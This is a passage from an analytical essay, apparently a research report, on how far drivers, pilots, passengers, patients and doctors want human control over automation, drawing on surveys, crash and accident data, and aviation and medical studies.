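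Partial automation takes over more of the driving, and owners use it selectively. They are most likely to use it on high-speed roads, according to IIHS, which also found little evidence that it prevents crashes. Nissan Rogues with the company's system crashed less often than Rogues without any crash-avoidance technology, but the difference was just as large on slow roads, where the system does little. Other features of the cars, such as better headlights, or differences between their drivers probably explain the lower crash rate.

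Drivers therefore seem happy to let the car steer on a motorway for convenience, even with no proven gain in safety, as long as they remain in charge. The Verge Today (2024) reports that Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, while General Motors' and Tesla's stop centring the car. Drivers can't yet buy a car that does all the driving, so the popularity of partial automation doesn't prove that they would choose it over full automation.

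### Who rides in robotaxis

The choice to ride in a robotaxi involves a different wish from the one in the Michigan surveys. A taxi passenger has already given up personal control, so in a robotaxi she loses only control by another human. Someone who would otherwise have driven herself loses both.

Weekly rides with Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Waymo (2026) had counted more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. Three months later the total was 271 million, an increase of about 4 million miles a week.

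As far as anyone can tell, the surveys were right, because a willing minority is large enough to fill these cars many times over. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a survey of 1,112 American citizens, 36 percent had been in a driverless car or thought they would want to ride in one. About 19 percent said that driverless taxis operated in their own city or town, and 3 percent said they had taken one there. Roughly one in six people who knew of a local service had therefore used it. That share is well below 36 percent, but it rests on some 30 riders, and many people seldom take taxis of any kind. The number of cars also limits ridership, and bills in some places would limit it further by requiring a human operator on board.

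People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with the idea than those who haven't. Batur and Pendyala found that 72 percent of riders would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21 percent of everyone else. In the Pew survey, 40 percent of riders and 5 percent of non-riders were extremely or very comfortable. Much of the gap must come from self-selection, since nervous people tend not to book a ride. A 2024 JD Power study, summarised in InTransition's *Safety Ranks #1 for Consumers of Robotaxis*, found that confidence was 20 percent in the general population, 34 percent among people in robotaxi cities who had seen the cars but not ridden in them, and 76 percent among riders. Familiarity probably explains some of the difference, although residents of San Francisco or Phoenix may have been more open to the idea anyway.

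Riding in AI-powered vehicles doesn't seem to change people's wish to be able to take over. Batur and Pendyala found that riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to consider AI-powered transport more reliable, yet just as likely to want manual control if something went wrong. Either this wish has little to do with how often people expect the car to fail, or people think an emergency brake is worth having even if they rarely need it. The second reason is sensible, so the result is only modest evidence that people are attached to manual control.

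### Changing gear by hand

Manual gearboxes are a clearer example. The driver of a manual car operates the clutch and selects each gear, which an automatic gearbox does for her. Modern automatics generally change gear at least as smoothly as a good driver, and there is little reason to think changing gear by hand makes a journey safer. Some enthusiasts say it keeps them alert, but they describe the pleasure of driving as their main reason for seeking out manual sports cars.

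Hyundai's Ioniq 5 N, an electric car with no gears to change, has a mode that imitates them. The driver pulls paddles and feels a jolt at each simulated shift. The mode doesn't make trips faster or safer, so drivers who want it must want it out of enjoyment, habit or identity, which are all forms of attachment.

Sales of manual cars are a poor measure of how common this attachment is. In much of Europe, manual cars were cheaper and more common for decades, so many people bought them without caring either way. In the United States, where automatics became standard long ago, most drivers gave up changing gear with little regret. The same might happen with steering, although that would be a bigger change because people who stop steering are no longer driving.

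### How driverless cars compare with human drivers

The most extensive crash comparison comes from Waymo itself. It covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. It includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
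|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo counts its own crashes using reports it must file with the federal safety regulator, and anyone can download the data. Crash rates for human drivers come from police records for the same areas, and Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Peer-reviewed papers describe the method.

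Some obvious objections don't change the result much. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the many minor injuries that people don't report to the police. Without this correction, its cars would still have about 74 percent fewer injury crashes. Its cars are also newer than the average car, but a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles compared them with recent models and still found 90 percent fewer claims for bodily injury.

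Other limits are more serious. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of these cities gets much snow. The cars drive only on urban roads that have been mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo doesn't publish a separate result for deaths, because it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a difference. The 95 percent figure is based on about three serious crashes, where human rates would predict about 58, so the reduction is clearly large but its exact size is uncertain. The record also covers only one company, so it doesn't show how safe a rival's car would be, or a private car that had to drive on a farm track in winter.

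### How much refusal could a belief about safety explain?

The belief that driving yourself is safer could explain most of the preference for manual control. In the YouGov survey, 72 percent thought a car was safer with themselves at the wheel than without a driver, and 8 percent thought the opposite. In Gallup's poll, a similar share, 73 percent, said they would rather own a car they drive. The two polls questioned different people, so the match may be a coincidence, but clearly enough people hold the belief to account for nearly all of those who prefer to drive.

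The belief mostly reflects confidence in human drivers in general, rather than in one's own driving. When YouGov replaced "you" with "an average person", 65 percent still thought the human driver was safer. Asking about respondents' own driving raised the share by ten points among men, four among women, eight among people 65 or older, and hardly at all among those under 30.

JD Power's findings also point to safety. Sixty percent of vehicle owners named personal safety as a concern, and 58 percent named the handling of emergencies. Fifty-four percent had high trust in a self-driving car to pick up food, but only 31 percent would trust one to transport children. The owner isn't driving in either case, so the difference can't come from a love of driving.

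Enjoyment does matter, however. An online survey across 109 countries found that, on average, people enjoyed manual driving more than any automated kind. In Gallup's 2018 poll, 36 percent of people who didn't much enjoy driving would own a driverless car, compared with 11 percent of those who enjoyed it a great deal and 19 percent of respondents overall. If everyone had been as willing as those who didn't much enjoy driving, the overall figure would have been 17 points higher. Enjoyment might therefore explain why a little under a quarter of the 75 percent who wanted to drive themselves did so.

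This is a rough estimate. People who love driving may also think they are unusually good at it, in which case the true share is smaller. But the estimate leaves out habit and identity. It also can't explain why men are more willing than women to use driverless cars, even though 41 percent of men and only 27 percent of women in the same poll enjoyed driving a great deal.

Two polls suggest that proof of safety wouldn't persuade everyone to use driverless cars. In a 2018 Gallup poll, more than half of respondents said they would never want to use one, even after government regulators had certified it. *Robotaxis still not mainstream*, from hi-tech.ua, describes a March 2026 poll of 2,081 people in which trust remained limited even when the question assumed that the cars were completely safe. Some of these people are surely attached to driving, but others may not have believed that the cars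 would be safe.

Whether the evidence justifies the belief depends on where the person lives. A driver in rural Minnesota has good reason to be sceptical, because nobody has shown that a driverless car is safer on her roads in winter. A driver in central Phoenix has much less reason. To match Waymo there and in its other cities, a person would have to be in injury crashes at less than a fifth of the average driver's rate. Careful, sober drivers crash less often than average, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers, but even they can do only so much to avoid a car that runs a red light. It is hard to believe that 72 percent of adults are five times safer than the average.

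In the cities where Waymo operates, much of the refusal probably comes from a mistaken instrumental reason, the belief that people drive more safely than driverless cars. Better information ought to reduce it, but Gallup's respondents have become more convinced that people are the safer drivers even as the record of driverless cars has grown longer and better. They may never have seen the crash figures, or they may not believe a company that publishes its own.

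## Do pilots and passengers want a human flying?

Most passengers want a human flying their airliner, and most pilots want to do the flying themselves. Both groups mainly cite safety. They have a stronger case than the drivers who distrust robotaxis in Phoenix, because nobody has yet shown that an airliner with fewer than two pilots is as safe as today's airliners.

### What would get passengers on board

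In 2017 the Swiss bank UBS asked about 8,000 people whether they would take a flight without a pilot. Fifty-four percent were unwilling and 17 percent were willing. About half said they would not take one even if the ticket were cheaper. Younger people were more open to the idea, and Americans were more open than the French or the Germans.

*Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft* (2025) reports a smaller survey of 312 passengers, in which 23 percent would definitely or probably board a pilotless plane and 61 percent were unlikely to. This doesn't show that opinion has softened since 2017, because the researchers recruited people online and through social media, and 93 percent of respondents were between 18 and 34, an age group that was already keener on the idea in the UBS survey.

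These passengers worried mainly about results. Seventy-three percent named technical reliability, 62 percent cybersecurity and 55 percent decisions in an emergency. Only 12 percent had high confidence in automation handling a whole flight, although 42 percent agreed that automation generally makes flying safer. The two answers are compatible because automation can make flying safer while pilots supervise it. Airliners have been able to land themselves in fog for decades, but with pilots watching and able to take over.

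The most informative question was whether passengers would fly if pilotless aircraft had a better safety record than human pilots. In that case, 78 percent were likely or highly likely to fly, and only 19 percent were unlikely to. Judging by these hypothetical answers, a better record would remove roughly two thirds of the refusals. Some of the remaining fifth of passengers may want a human in charge regardless of safety.

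In the car polls, by contrast, many people refused even when the question assumed that the car was safe or certified. Airline passengers may differ because they have no driving to give up, but the difference could also come from the age of this sample.

When passengers chose the factors that would most influence them, more picked a proven safety record (223) than cost (156). Asked about their wider worries over technology, 26 percent chose humans losing control to robots and AI, slightly more than chose job losses. This is the closest the survey comes to showing that people want human control for its own sake, although they may fear losing control because of what the machines would then do.

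Building the safety record that passengers want will take a long time. The usual design target for critical airliner systems is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would need 250 years to fly a billion hours. Matching the accident record of today's airlines would take less flying, but fatal accidents happen only once in several million flights, so even that comparison would take years. Robotaxis could build a useful record quickly because human drivers crash so often. Cargo flights could supply some of the evidence, and until they do, it is sensible for a passenger to refuse to board.

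### Why pilots want to fly by hand

The same researchers questioned 15 professional pilots. Fourteen agreed that automation has made flying safer, and twelve opposed removing pilots from the cockpit entirely. Only one thought a pilotless aircraft could match human decisions in an emergency. The sample is too small to represent the profession, particularly since an older survey across 12 nations found that pilots' attitudes to automation vary a good deal by country.

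The pilots' motives were mixed. About 70 percent saw pilotless aircraft as a long-term threat to pilots' jobs. One wrote that removing the pilot "removes the conscience of the flight", which sounds more like professional identity than a claim about accident rates. But when asked what would make them accept such aircraft, pilots most often named fail-safe backup systems, approval by regulators worldwide and open safety data, all of which engineers and regulators could in principle supply.

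Many pilots also want to steer by hand more often on ordinary flights, where the autopilot does most of the flying. They have a good safety reason, because skills fade without practice and an autopilot tends to disconnect when something has already gone wrong. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and the crew never regained control. All 228 people on board died.

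Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, measured how practice affects manual flying. They had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand in a simulator, and compared them by fleet (short-haul or long-haul) and by rank (captain or first officer). Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, strayed further from the correct path. Fleet predicted precision better than rank did, and recent practice predicted it better than total experience.

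Casner and colleagues (2014) looked at a wider set of skills in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation was available. The pilots still controlled the aircraft and scanned the instruments quite well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument.

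The two results fit together if hand-flying skills lose precision before they become unsafe. Both support regular practice, but Casner's suggests that steering by hand on a clear day exercises the skills pilots retain best. A pilot concerned about safety should be just as keen to practise with the map switched off and a faulty airspeed reading. One who only wants to hand-fly approaches in good weather probably enjoys flying, which is a good reason but a different one. The need for practice also doesn't show that a human should fly every approach, since airlines can provide much of that practice in simulators.

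### Leaving one pilot alone in the cruise

European rules require two pilots on commercial jets and on any commercial aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed relaxing this rule during the cruise, so that one pilot flies alone for two hours or more while the other sleeps. Airlines might then need fewer pilots on long-haul flights, which now carry extra crew so that pilots can rest. A possible later step is one pilot for the entire flight.

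Current European guidance already lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes while the other stays awake. The pilot who napped then has 20 minutes to wake up properly before taking control. The proposal would make periods with only one pilot awake longer and a routine part of the flight.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this would provide an equivalent level of safety, meaning that it would be at least as safe as the arrangement it replaces. The study, *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), first describes how two pilots handle each kind of event on a flight, from a routine radio call to a fire. The team then worked through the same events with one pilot at the controls and asked what would replace the missing colleague. They drew on earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots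 and experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators.

| Problem | What a second pilot provides | What the team found for one pilot |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot falls ill | A colleague noticed subtle incapacitation after 90 seconds on average in a 1971 simulation | No single instrument detects every form of it |
| Tiredness | Company, and somebody watching | 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off |
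| An emergency during the rest period | A colleague who is already alert | Grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes |
| Mistakes | Each pilot checks the other | One pilot made an error in choosing an airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected it only once the colleague was back |
| Needing the toilet | Pilots take turns | The pilot must stay strapped in, though healthy pilots average little more than two hours between visits |

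If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. In that time, the sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask.

Some results were more favorable to the proposal. The lone pilots found their workload comfortable in one experiment, and crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they normally did. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, which weakens the second result. The experiments also had few participants, and the manufacturers did not share details of several systems they plan to build.

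Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which doesn't mean they showed the proposal to be dangerous. Under this test, whoever wants the change must prove that it would be as safe, so missing evidence counts against it. That seems right for an aircraft with 300 people on board, but it means we can't infer from a refusal how much safety the second pilot adds.

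American accident records from the 1980s, cited in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), give a rough idea of how much a second pilot matters. Pilots became incapacitated 32 times on charter and other on-demand flights, and 32 people died, all of them on single-pilot flights. On scheduled airlines, pilots became incapacitated 51 times, and the other pilot landed safely every time. The single-pilot aircraft had none of the emergency automation that engineers can fit now, so the figures overstate the danger of a modern version. But a replacement for the second pilot would still have to match the scheduled airlines' record.

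However, it wouldn't have to match a perfect colleague. In a survey by their union federation, three in four European pilots reported having briefly fallen asleep in the cockpit, according to the airliners.de article *ECA sieht kaum Fortschritte beim Ermüdungsmanagement der Airlines*. On the Air France flight, two co-pilots were at the controls while the captain rested. They failed to diagnose the stall, and the captain, who returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, couldn't save the aircraft. The accident is evidence against relying on a pilot who has to come back from a bunk, and against assuming that two people will catch each other's errors.

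EASA limited its conclusion to current cockpit designs. It now intends to develop a "Smart Cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors whether pilots are alert, and to try it with two pilots on board before considering anything else. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is also moving towards AI requirements tailored to different parts of aviation.

### Forty years of exemptions for small jets

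The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), once gave permission despite the same lack of data that was grounds for refusal in Europe four decades later. In 1984 it began allowing one pilot to fly certain Cessna Citation business jets that normally require two. According to the FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026), it reasoned at the time that no data specifically showed a loss of safety.

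The FAA ended these exemptions in September 2026 after finding that they did not provide an equivalent level of safety. Over 18 years, the exempted jets had about twice as many accidents per aircraft as other Citation models. But those models were also flown by a single pilot, so the comparison can't show whether a second pilot would have made the exempted jets safer. It also doesn't account for how many hours each aircraft flew.

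Poor training may explain much of the difference. The FAA found incomplete and falsified records. It withdrew or refused to extend the exemptions of 13 of the 14 training providers in one category because they had broken the conditions or not answered its questions. These failures are a good reason to end a scheme that depends on special training, but they are weak evidence about the value of a co-pilot.

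The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, has offered a more relevant comparison. He told an industry conference that the exempted flights had more than twice the accident record of two-pilot flights, according to AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026). The notice makes a different comparison, and industry groups have asked for the underlying data (Ryan, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*, 2026). Bedford remains open to an alternative in which owners would modify the aircraft and pilots would take extra training.

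### The unions' case

Pilots' unions want two pilots in the cockpit throughout every flight. Federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) wrote *Extended Minimum Crew Operations* for the 2025 assembly of the United Nations aviation agency. The paper lists much the same hazards as the European study and adds that junior pilots learn by flying alongside experienced ones. The federations also set a higher bar than the regulator, since they want any change to the two-pilot standard to improve safety, not merely preserve it.

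The unions are open about having jobs to protect. ITF's campaign page *Safety Starts With 2* calls smaller crews the leading edge of "automation-driven de-staffing" and warns, "Today the cockpit. Tomorrow the cabin, the ramp, the tower." ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* reports that the federation brought cabin crew, ground staff, controllers and engineers into the pilots' campaign in December 2026.

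The unions' interest in protecting jobs doesn't make their safety argument wrong, and the companies on the other side want to save money. The European research team, which had no jobs at stake, reached the same conclusion about current aircraft. It found no adequate substitute for a second pilot's monitoring and cross-checking. But the unions go beyond that evidence when they oppose any future reduction in crew, whatever the technology. That part of their position is more likely to rest on jobs and identity.

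The proposal may save less money than either side assumes. Rutten and colleagues expect no real savings unless regulators also let pilots work longer shifts, and they saw no sign of that happening. The unions argue that cost-cutting drives the proposal, but also that it would raise airlines' costs. Both claims could be true if the manufacturers have miscalculated.

### The computer that fighter pilots accept

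Pilots don't object to every machine that takes over. Since 2014, American F-16 fighters have carried an automatic ground-collision avoidance system that can take the controls from the pilot. It compares the jet's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the jet is about to pass the last point where it could still clear the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot.

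In 2016 the US Air Force released footage from an F-16 whose student pilot had blacked out in a hard turn over Arizona. The jet dived towards the desert while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, and then the system pulled the jet up. The Air Force credits the technology with saving more than ten pilots.

To make the system acceptable to pilots, its designers put avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way ahead of preventing crashes. It therefore waits so long to act that a pilot who was conscious and aware of the ground would almost always have pulled up already. Pilots can also override it. Earlier systems had annoyed them with false warnings. Researchers who followed F-16 pilots after the system was introduced found that reports of crashes it had prevented strengthened their trust.

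A pilot gives up very little control for this protection. He still flies the whole mission, enjoys it as much as before and keeps his job, and the system intervenes only when he is about to die. Pilots would give up much more under the airline proposal. A pilot would lose a colleague for hours at a time, and perhaps eventually a career, while the airline would keep any savings.

Airline pilots might well welcome a similar rescue system that detected when a pilot had collapsed and kept the aircraft safe. EASA plans to put such technology into two-pilot cockpits first. If it works, pilots' use of it will produce the evidence manufacturers need to argue that an airliner needs only one pilot.

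## Do patients and doctors want a human to decide?

Most patients want a doctor to make the final decision about their care, even if an AI system is just as accurate. Far fewer want to make that decision alone. Doctors are happy for software to do their paperwork as long as they can check it. When patients operate a machine themselves, such as a robotic arm for wheelchair users, many would rather control it manually and do a task slowly than let software do it better.

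### How much control patients want over their own care

Researchers often measure how much control patients want with the Control Preferences Scale, a set of five cards that each describe a way to choose a treatment. On the first card the patient decides alone. On the second she decides after hearing the doctor's opinion, on the third they share the decision equally, and on the fourth the doctor decides after hearing her opinion. On the fifth she leaves everything to the doctor. Researchers usually call the first two answers active, the third collaborative and the last two passive.

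*Preferred Roles in Treatment Decision Making Among Patients With Cancer* (Singh, 2010) pooled six studies of 3,491 patients in the United States and Canada. About 26 percent preferred an active role, 49 percent a collaborative one and 25 percent a passive one. Only 5 percent wanted to decide entirely alone. *Patient preferences for shared decisions*, a review of 115 studies, found that a majority of patients preferred sharing decisions in 63 percent of the studies.

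Some patients get more control than they want. In Singh's data, 22 percent had less say than they would have liked, and 17 percent had more. Those who had more resemble the people in Freundt and colleagues' lottery experiment who would pay to avoid choosing.

Older and less educated patients were more willing to leave decisions to the doctor. Of those with only a grade-school education, 49 percent preferred a passive role, compared with 22 percent of those who had studied beyond high school. Men and women gave similar answers overall, but women preferred a somewhat more active role after Singh adjusted for age, country and cancer stage. Americans wanted more control than Canadians, but some of that difference may come from when they were asked rather than their nationality. Nearly nine in ten of the Americans were cancer survivors, while the Canadians answered around the time of their diagnosis.

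Preferences vary widely between groups of patients. In *The role of medication timing and patient involvement in adherence to treatment*, 60 percent of 304 people with high blood pressure preferred a passive role. In *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*, only 8 percent of 71 kidney-transplant patients did. The transplant patients had lived with a serious illness and volunteered for a trial, so they were probably unusually involved in their care. Older people do not always defer to doctors. *The Treatment Decision-making Preferences of Patients with Prostate Cancer Should Be Recorded* cites a study of 3,312 Germans over 64, recruited at routine check-ups, in which 46 percent preferred an active role.

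Patients' answers also depend on the question. According to the review *Congruence between patients’ preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making*, a passive role was the most common preference in 12 of 29 groups of patients asked about medical decisions in general, but in only 2 of 22 groups asked about a particular treatment. People may care more about having a say when they can picture the choice.

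Patients can also want to know what is going on without wanting to decide. *Information, deliberation, and decisional control preferences for participation in medical decision‐making* reports that almost three quarters of the Chinese cancer patients surveyed strongly wanted information and discussion, while nearly two thirds had little wish to control the decision.

A patient who leaves the decision to her doctor but objects to an AI system taking the doctor's place wants another human to have control. She may well value human control as a means to a better decision. In *Patients' Preferences for Participation in Treatment Decision-Making at the End of Life*, an interview study of people with advanced cancer, every patient wanted the physician to take part because of the physician's knowledge and experience. An AI system could in principle have more knowledge and experience than a physician.

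### Who should have the final say?

To try to remove that reason, the largest recent survey asked patients to suppose that AI was about as accurate as doctors. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries during 2023. The table shows how they wanted diagnoses to be made.

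| Preferred arrangement | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 6.6% |
| Doctors and AI together, with doctors making the final decision | 72.9% |
| Doctors and AI together, with equal authority | 13.6% |
| Doctors and AI together, with AI making the final decision | 2.5% |
| AI alone | 4.4% |

Very few patients wanted to keep AI out. Wanting both a doctor and AI is sensible, since two equally accurate judges might catch each other's mistakes, although trials of doctors diagnosing with and without AI have had mixed results. But equal accuracy gives no reason to prefer either one for the final decision. Among patients who wanted doctors and AI to work together and one of them to decide, 29 times as many chose the doctor as chose the AI.

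This is good evidence that people want a human to decide for reasons other than accuracy, but it doesn't prove that they want it for its own sake. Some patients may not have believed the premise. Others may want someone they can question or hold responsible. Some laws now reflect that wish by requiring a physician to make certain insurance coverage decisions. None of the five answer choices gave the patient the final say, so the question doesn't measure whether patients want control themselves.

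The preference is also weaker than it looks. In the same survey, 43 percent said they would trust a highly accurate AI to make a vital decision for them, and 30 percent disagreed. Only about 20 percent wanted AI to have equal or greater authority than doctors. So at least a fifth of patients apparently want doctors to have more authority than AI but would still trust such an AI with a vital decision.

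Sicker patients trusted AI less. Only 26 percent of those in very poor health would trust it with a vital decision, compared with 50 percent of those in very good health. The group in very poor health contained only about 200 people, but the difference remained after Busch and colleagues allowed for differences between hospitals. They suggest that depression or bad experiences of health care may make sick people more sceptical. A simpler possibility is that very sick people were thinking about decisions they might soon face, while the question was hypothetical for healthy people.

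Men were a little more positive than women. About 51 percent of men and 45 percent of women had much or very much confidence that AI could improve health care. Age made no clear difference to general attitudes, though patients over 48 worried more about losing contact with their doctors. *Listening to Patients’ Voices on the Use of AI in Health Care* also found men more comfortable with AI, but it found people aged 65 and over more comfortable than younger adults, so the effect of age seems unsettled. These differences concern trust and comfort, and someone who trusts AI less won't necessarily insist more strongly that a doctor make the final decision.

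The patients in the hospital survey are not a representative sample of any country, because staff handed out questionnaires in places such as waiting rooms. Seventy-two percent knew little or nothing about AI, and they answered in 2023, when the systems were far less capable than they are now. However, smaller studies had similar results. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, a 2025 review, found nine studies on the question, and most patients in them preferred a physician who uses AI to either one working alone. Some patients were willing to trust AI alone, particularly if it was more accurate.

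### Giving up accuracy to keep a human

Some patients say they would accept less accuracy in exchange for a human. Donner, Knauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, studied 36 people in Berlin who were about to have a hip replaced. Twelve asked a doctor their questions in the usual way. For the other 24, the doctor typed the questions into ChatGPT and read out the answers. Half of these 24 got a version that could use the hospital's own information.

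Most patients in all three groups preferred a human doctor with less accurate information to a more accurate AI on its own, though they didn't dislike the chatbot. Patients whose doctor used the customised version asked more than twice as many questions as those who had only the doctor, and they were more satisfied with the information than those who got the ordinary version.

The ordinary chatbot gave partly or wholly false information in 15 of 39 answers, which the doctors corrected before the consultation ended. Patients who saw this had good reason to want a doctor present. But those who had seen only a doctor had the same preference, so the chatbot's mistakes can't be the whole explanation.

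In the hospital survey, 70% of patients similarly preferred a very accurate AI whose reasoning they could follow to an even more accurate one whose reasoning they couldn't. These answers resemble a control premium, with accuracy given up instead of money. But the answers had no consequences for the patients, and neither study specified how much accuracy they would lose. That amount matters because someone who would give up one correct diagnosis in a thousand for a human doctor might refuse to give up one in ten.

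A few patients want the final say over the AI themselves. Two thirds of the 42 heart patients surveyed in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* thought it important to be involved in deciding whether AI was used in their care. One insisted on deciding "even if it's 100% accurate" and better than humans. Others were content to leave the choice to their care team, as were several patients interviewed for *Exploring Patient Participation in AI-Supported Health Care*, who expected to do as the doctor said.

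### The fear of being treated as an average case

In their influential 2019 paper *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge argued that people resist medical AI because they see themselves as unique and expect a machine to treat them as an average case. In one experiment, students were offered a free stress assessment. About 40 percent signed up when a doctor would do it, compared with about 27 percent when a computer would, although the researchers described the two as equally accurate.

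Other experiments in the paper supported this explanation. The resistance was stronger among people who considered themselves more unusual. It disappeared when the researchers described the AI as tailored to each patient, or as only advising a doctor who made the decision.

On this account, a patient wants a human doctor because she expects a machine to miss something about her and produce a worse result. She may be wrong, since software can take account of hundreds of details in her record, while a busy doctor may know only a few. If she is, showing her how the system uses her details should reduce her resistance.

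A more recent survey casts doubt on part of this account. Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, gave 1,185 American adults six medical scenarios, such as deciding whether to have a biopsy. In each, the recommendation came from a doctor alone, a doctor with a risk calculator, or a doctor with AI. Participants trusted the doctor alone most and the doctor with AI least. The distrust therefore remained even with a doctor in charge, whereas the 2019 experiments suggest that a doctor's control would remove it.

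The results for the risk calculator are even harder to explain by a fear of being treated as average. Rossi and colleagues described the calculator as a simple formula that uses facts such as age, gender and smoking. That is much closer to treating someone as an average case than an AI that learns from large amounts of data. Yet people trusted a doctor with the calculator more than a doctor with AI, and they picked it as their favourite most often.

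A better explanation may be that people want to know where a recommendation comes from. But the survey told participants that a calculator can easily explain its result and that AI can't always, which may have produced some of the difference. Many comments also suggested that participants misunderstood how far AI can personalise a prediction, so the fear that Longoni and colleagues described probably still plays some part.

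People had less trust in a doctor who used AI than in one who didn't, but they said they would be about as willing to follow either doctor's recommendation.

### Asking a chatbot before the doctor

Many people already ask AI about their health without a doctor present. In a 2024 poll by the health research organisation KFF, about one in six American adults said they used chatbots for health information at least once a month. In January 2026, OpenAI said more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness.

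This doesn't contradict the surveys, because patients can ask a question without handing over a decision, and most want information even if they don't want to decide. People also seem to divide the work by task. In *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Diabetes Self-Management*, people with diabetes favoured AI for collecting and tracking data but preferred clinicians for treatment decisions.

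A chatbot can even increase personal control. Someone who asks it about a rash and then decides not to see a doctor has made her own medical decision without a professional, though it may be a bad one. Heavy use of chatbots is therefore weak evidence that people would let machines decide, and somewhat better evidence that they want to rely less on doctors for information.

### What doctors want to hand over

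Doctors can delegate record-keeping, a task most of them dislike. In *Understanding Clinician Perceptions of GenAI*, Fraile Navarro, Kocaballi and Berkovsky (2025) had 38 Australian general practitioners try a mock-up of an AI record system. It could extract information from a specialist's letter, summarise a patient's history or turn a conversation into notes, each at three levels of automation.

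With the specialist's letter, for example, the software at the lowest level highlighted possible diagnoses and drugs, and the doctor confirmed each one. At the middle level, it listed everything it had found, and the doctor chose what to keep. At the highest level, it selected everything in advance, so the doctor only had to remove what was wrong.

The middle level was the most popular for all three tasks. The paper's discussion gives it 42 percent support for the letter, 32 percent for summaries and 31 percent for notes of conversations. A table gives 53, 45 and 32 percent for "more automated", which appears to be the same option under another name. This discrepancy makes the exact shares unreliable, but in both sets of figures the most popular answer was less than full automation, which only 16 to 21 percent preferred.

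The doctors rated each step up in automation less safe than the one before. More than 70 percent rated the lowest level safe, or safe with caution, while 30 to 35 percent thought the highest was probably or definitely unsafe. These were opinions about a mock-up with invented patients, and most participants finished all nine exercises in under ten minutes. Nobody measured whether the notes contained more errors at the higher levels.

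Their worry is still plausible. At the highest level, a busy doctor can accept everything with one click, and one participant feared that this would make doctors complacent. But checking takes time, and another participant complained about the number of steps. The middle level seems to be a compromise.

Safety wasn't the only motive. One doctor wrote, "I want to write my own notes", and another wanted to "own and control" how the record was compiled. They may be attached to a familiar part of the job, or they may equally be prudent, since writing a note helps a doctor think and the doctor may have to defend it in court. The study can't separate these motives, and it covers paperwork, so it doesn't show how much of a diagnosis the same doctors would hand over.

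### Insulin pumps that adjust themselves

Some patients operate a medical machine every day, which makes them more like drivers. People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin because their bodies no longer make it. In an automated system, a sensor measures glucose every few minutes and software adjusts the dose from a pump. With most systems, users still enter their meals and can give themselves extra insulin.

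Letting an automated system make routine insulin adjustments improves glucose control. In a six-month trial by Brown and colleagues (2019), 112 people used an automated system and 56 used a sensor with a pump that they managed themselves. The automated group's glucose was in the target range 61 percent of the time before the trial and 71 percent during it, a gain of more than two hours a day. The other group's time in range stayed at 59 percent.

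Yet some people switch the automation off. Messer and colleagues (2020) followed 92 young people starting on an early commercial system, and 28 stopped using the automatic mode within six months. Those whose glucose control was worse to begin with were more likely to stop, so some of the people with the most to gain from the automation gave it up. Their main complaints were about calibrating the sensor, the number of alarms and the time the system took.

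These complaints are about nuisance, like the reasons drivers give for switching off lane-keeping. They suggest that the young people wanted less work rather than more control. Later systems need less calibration, which should help.

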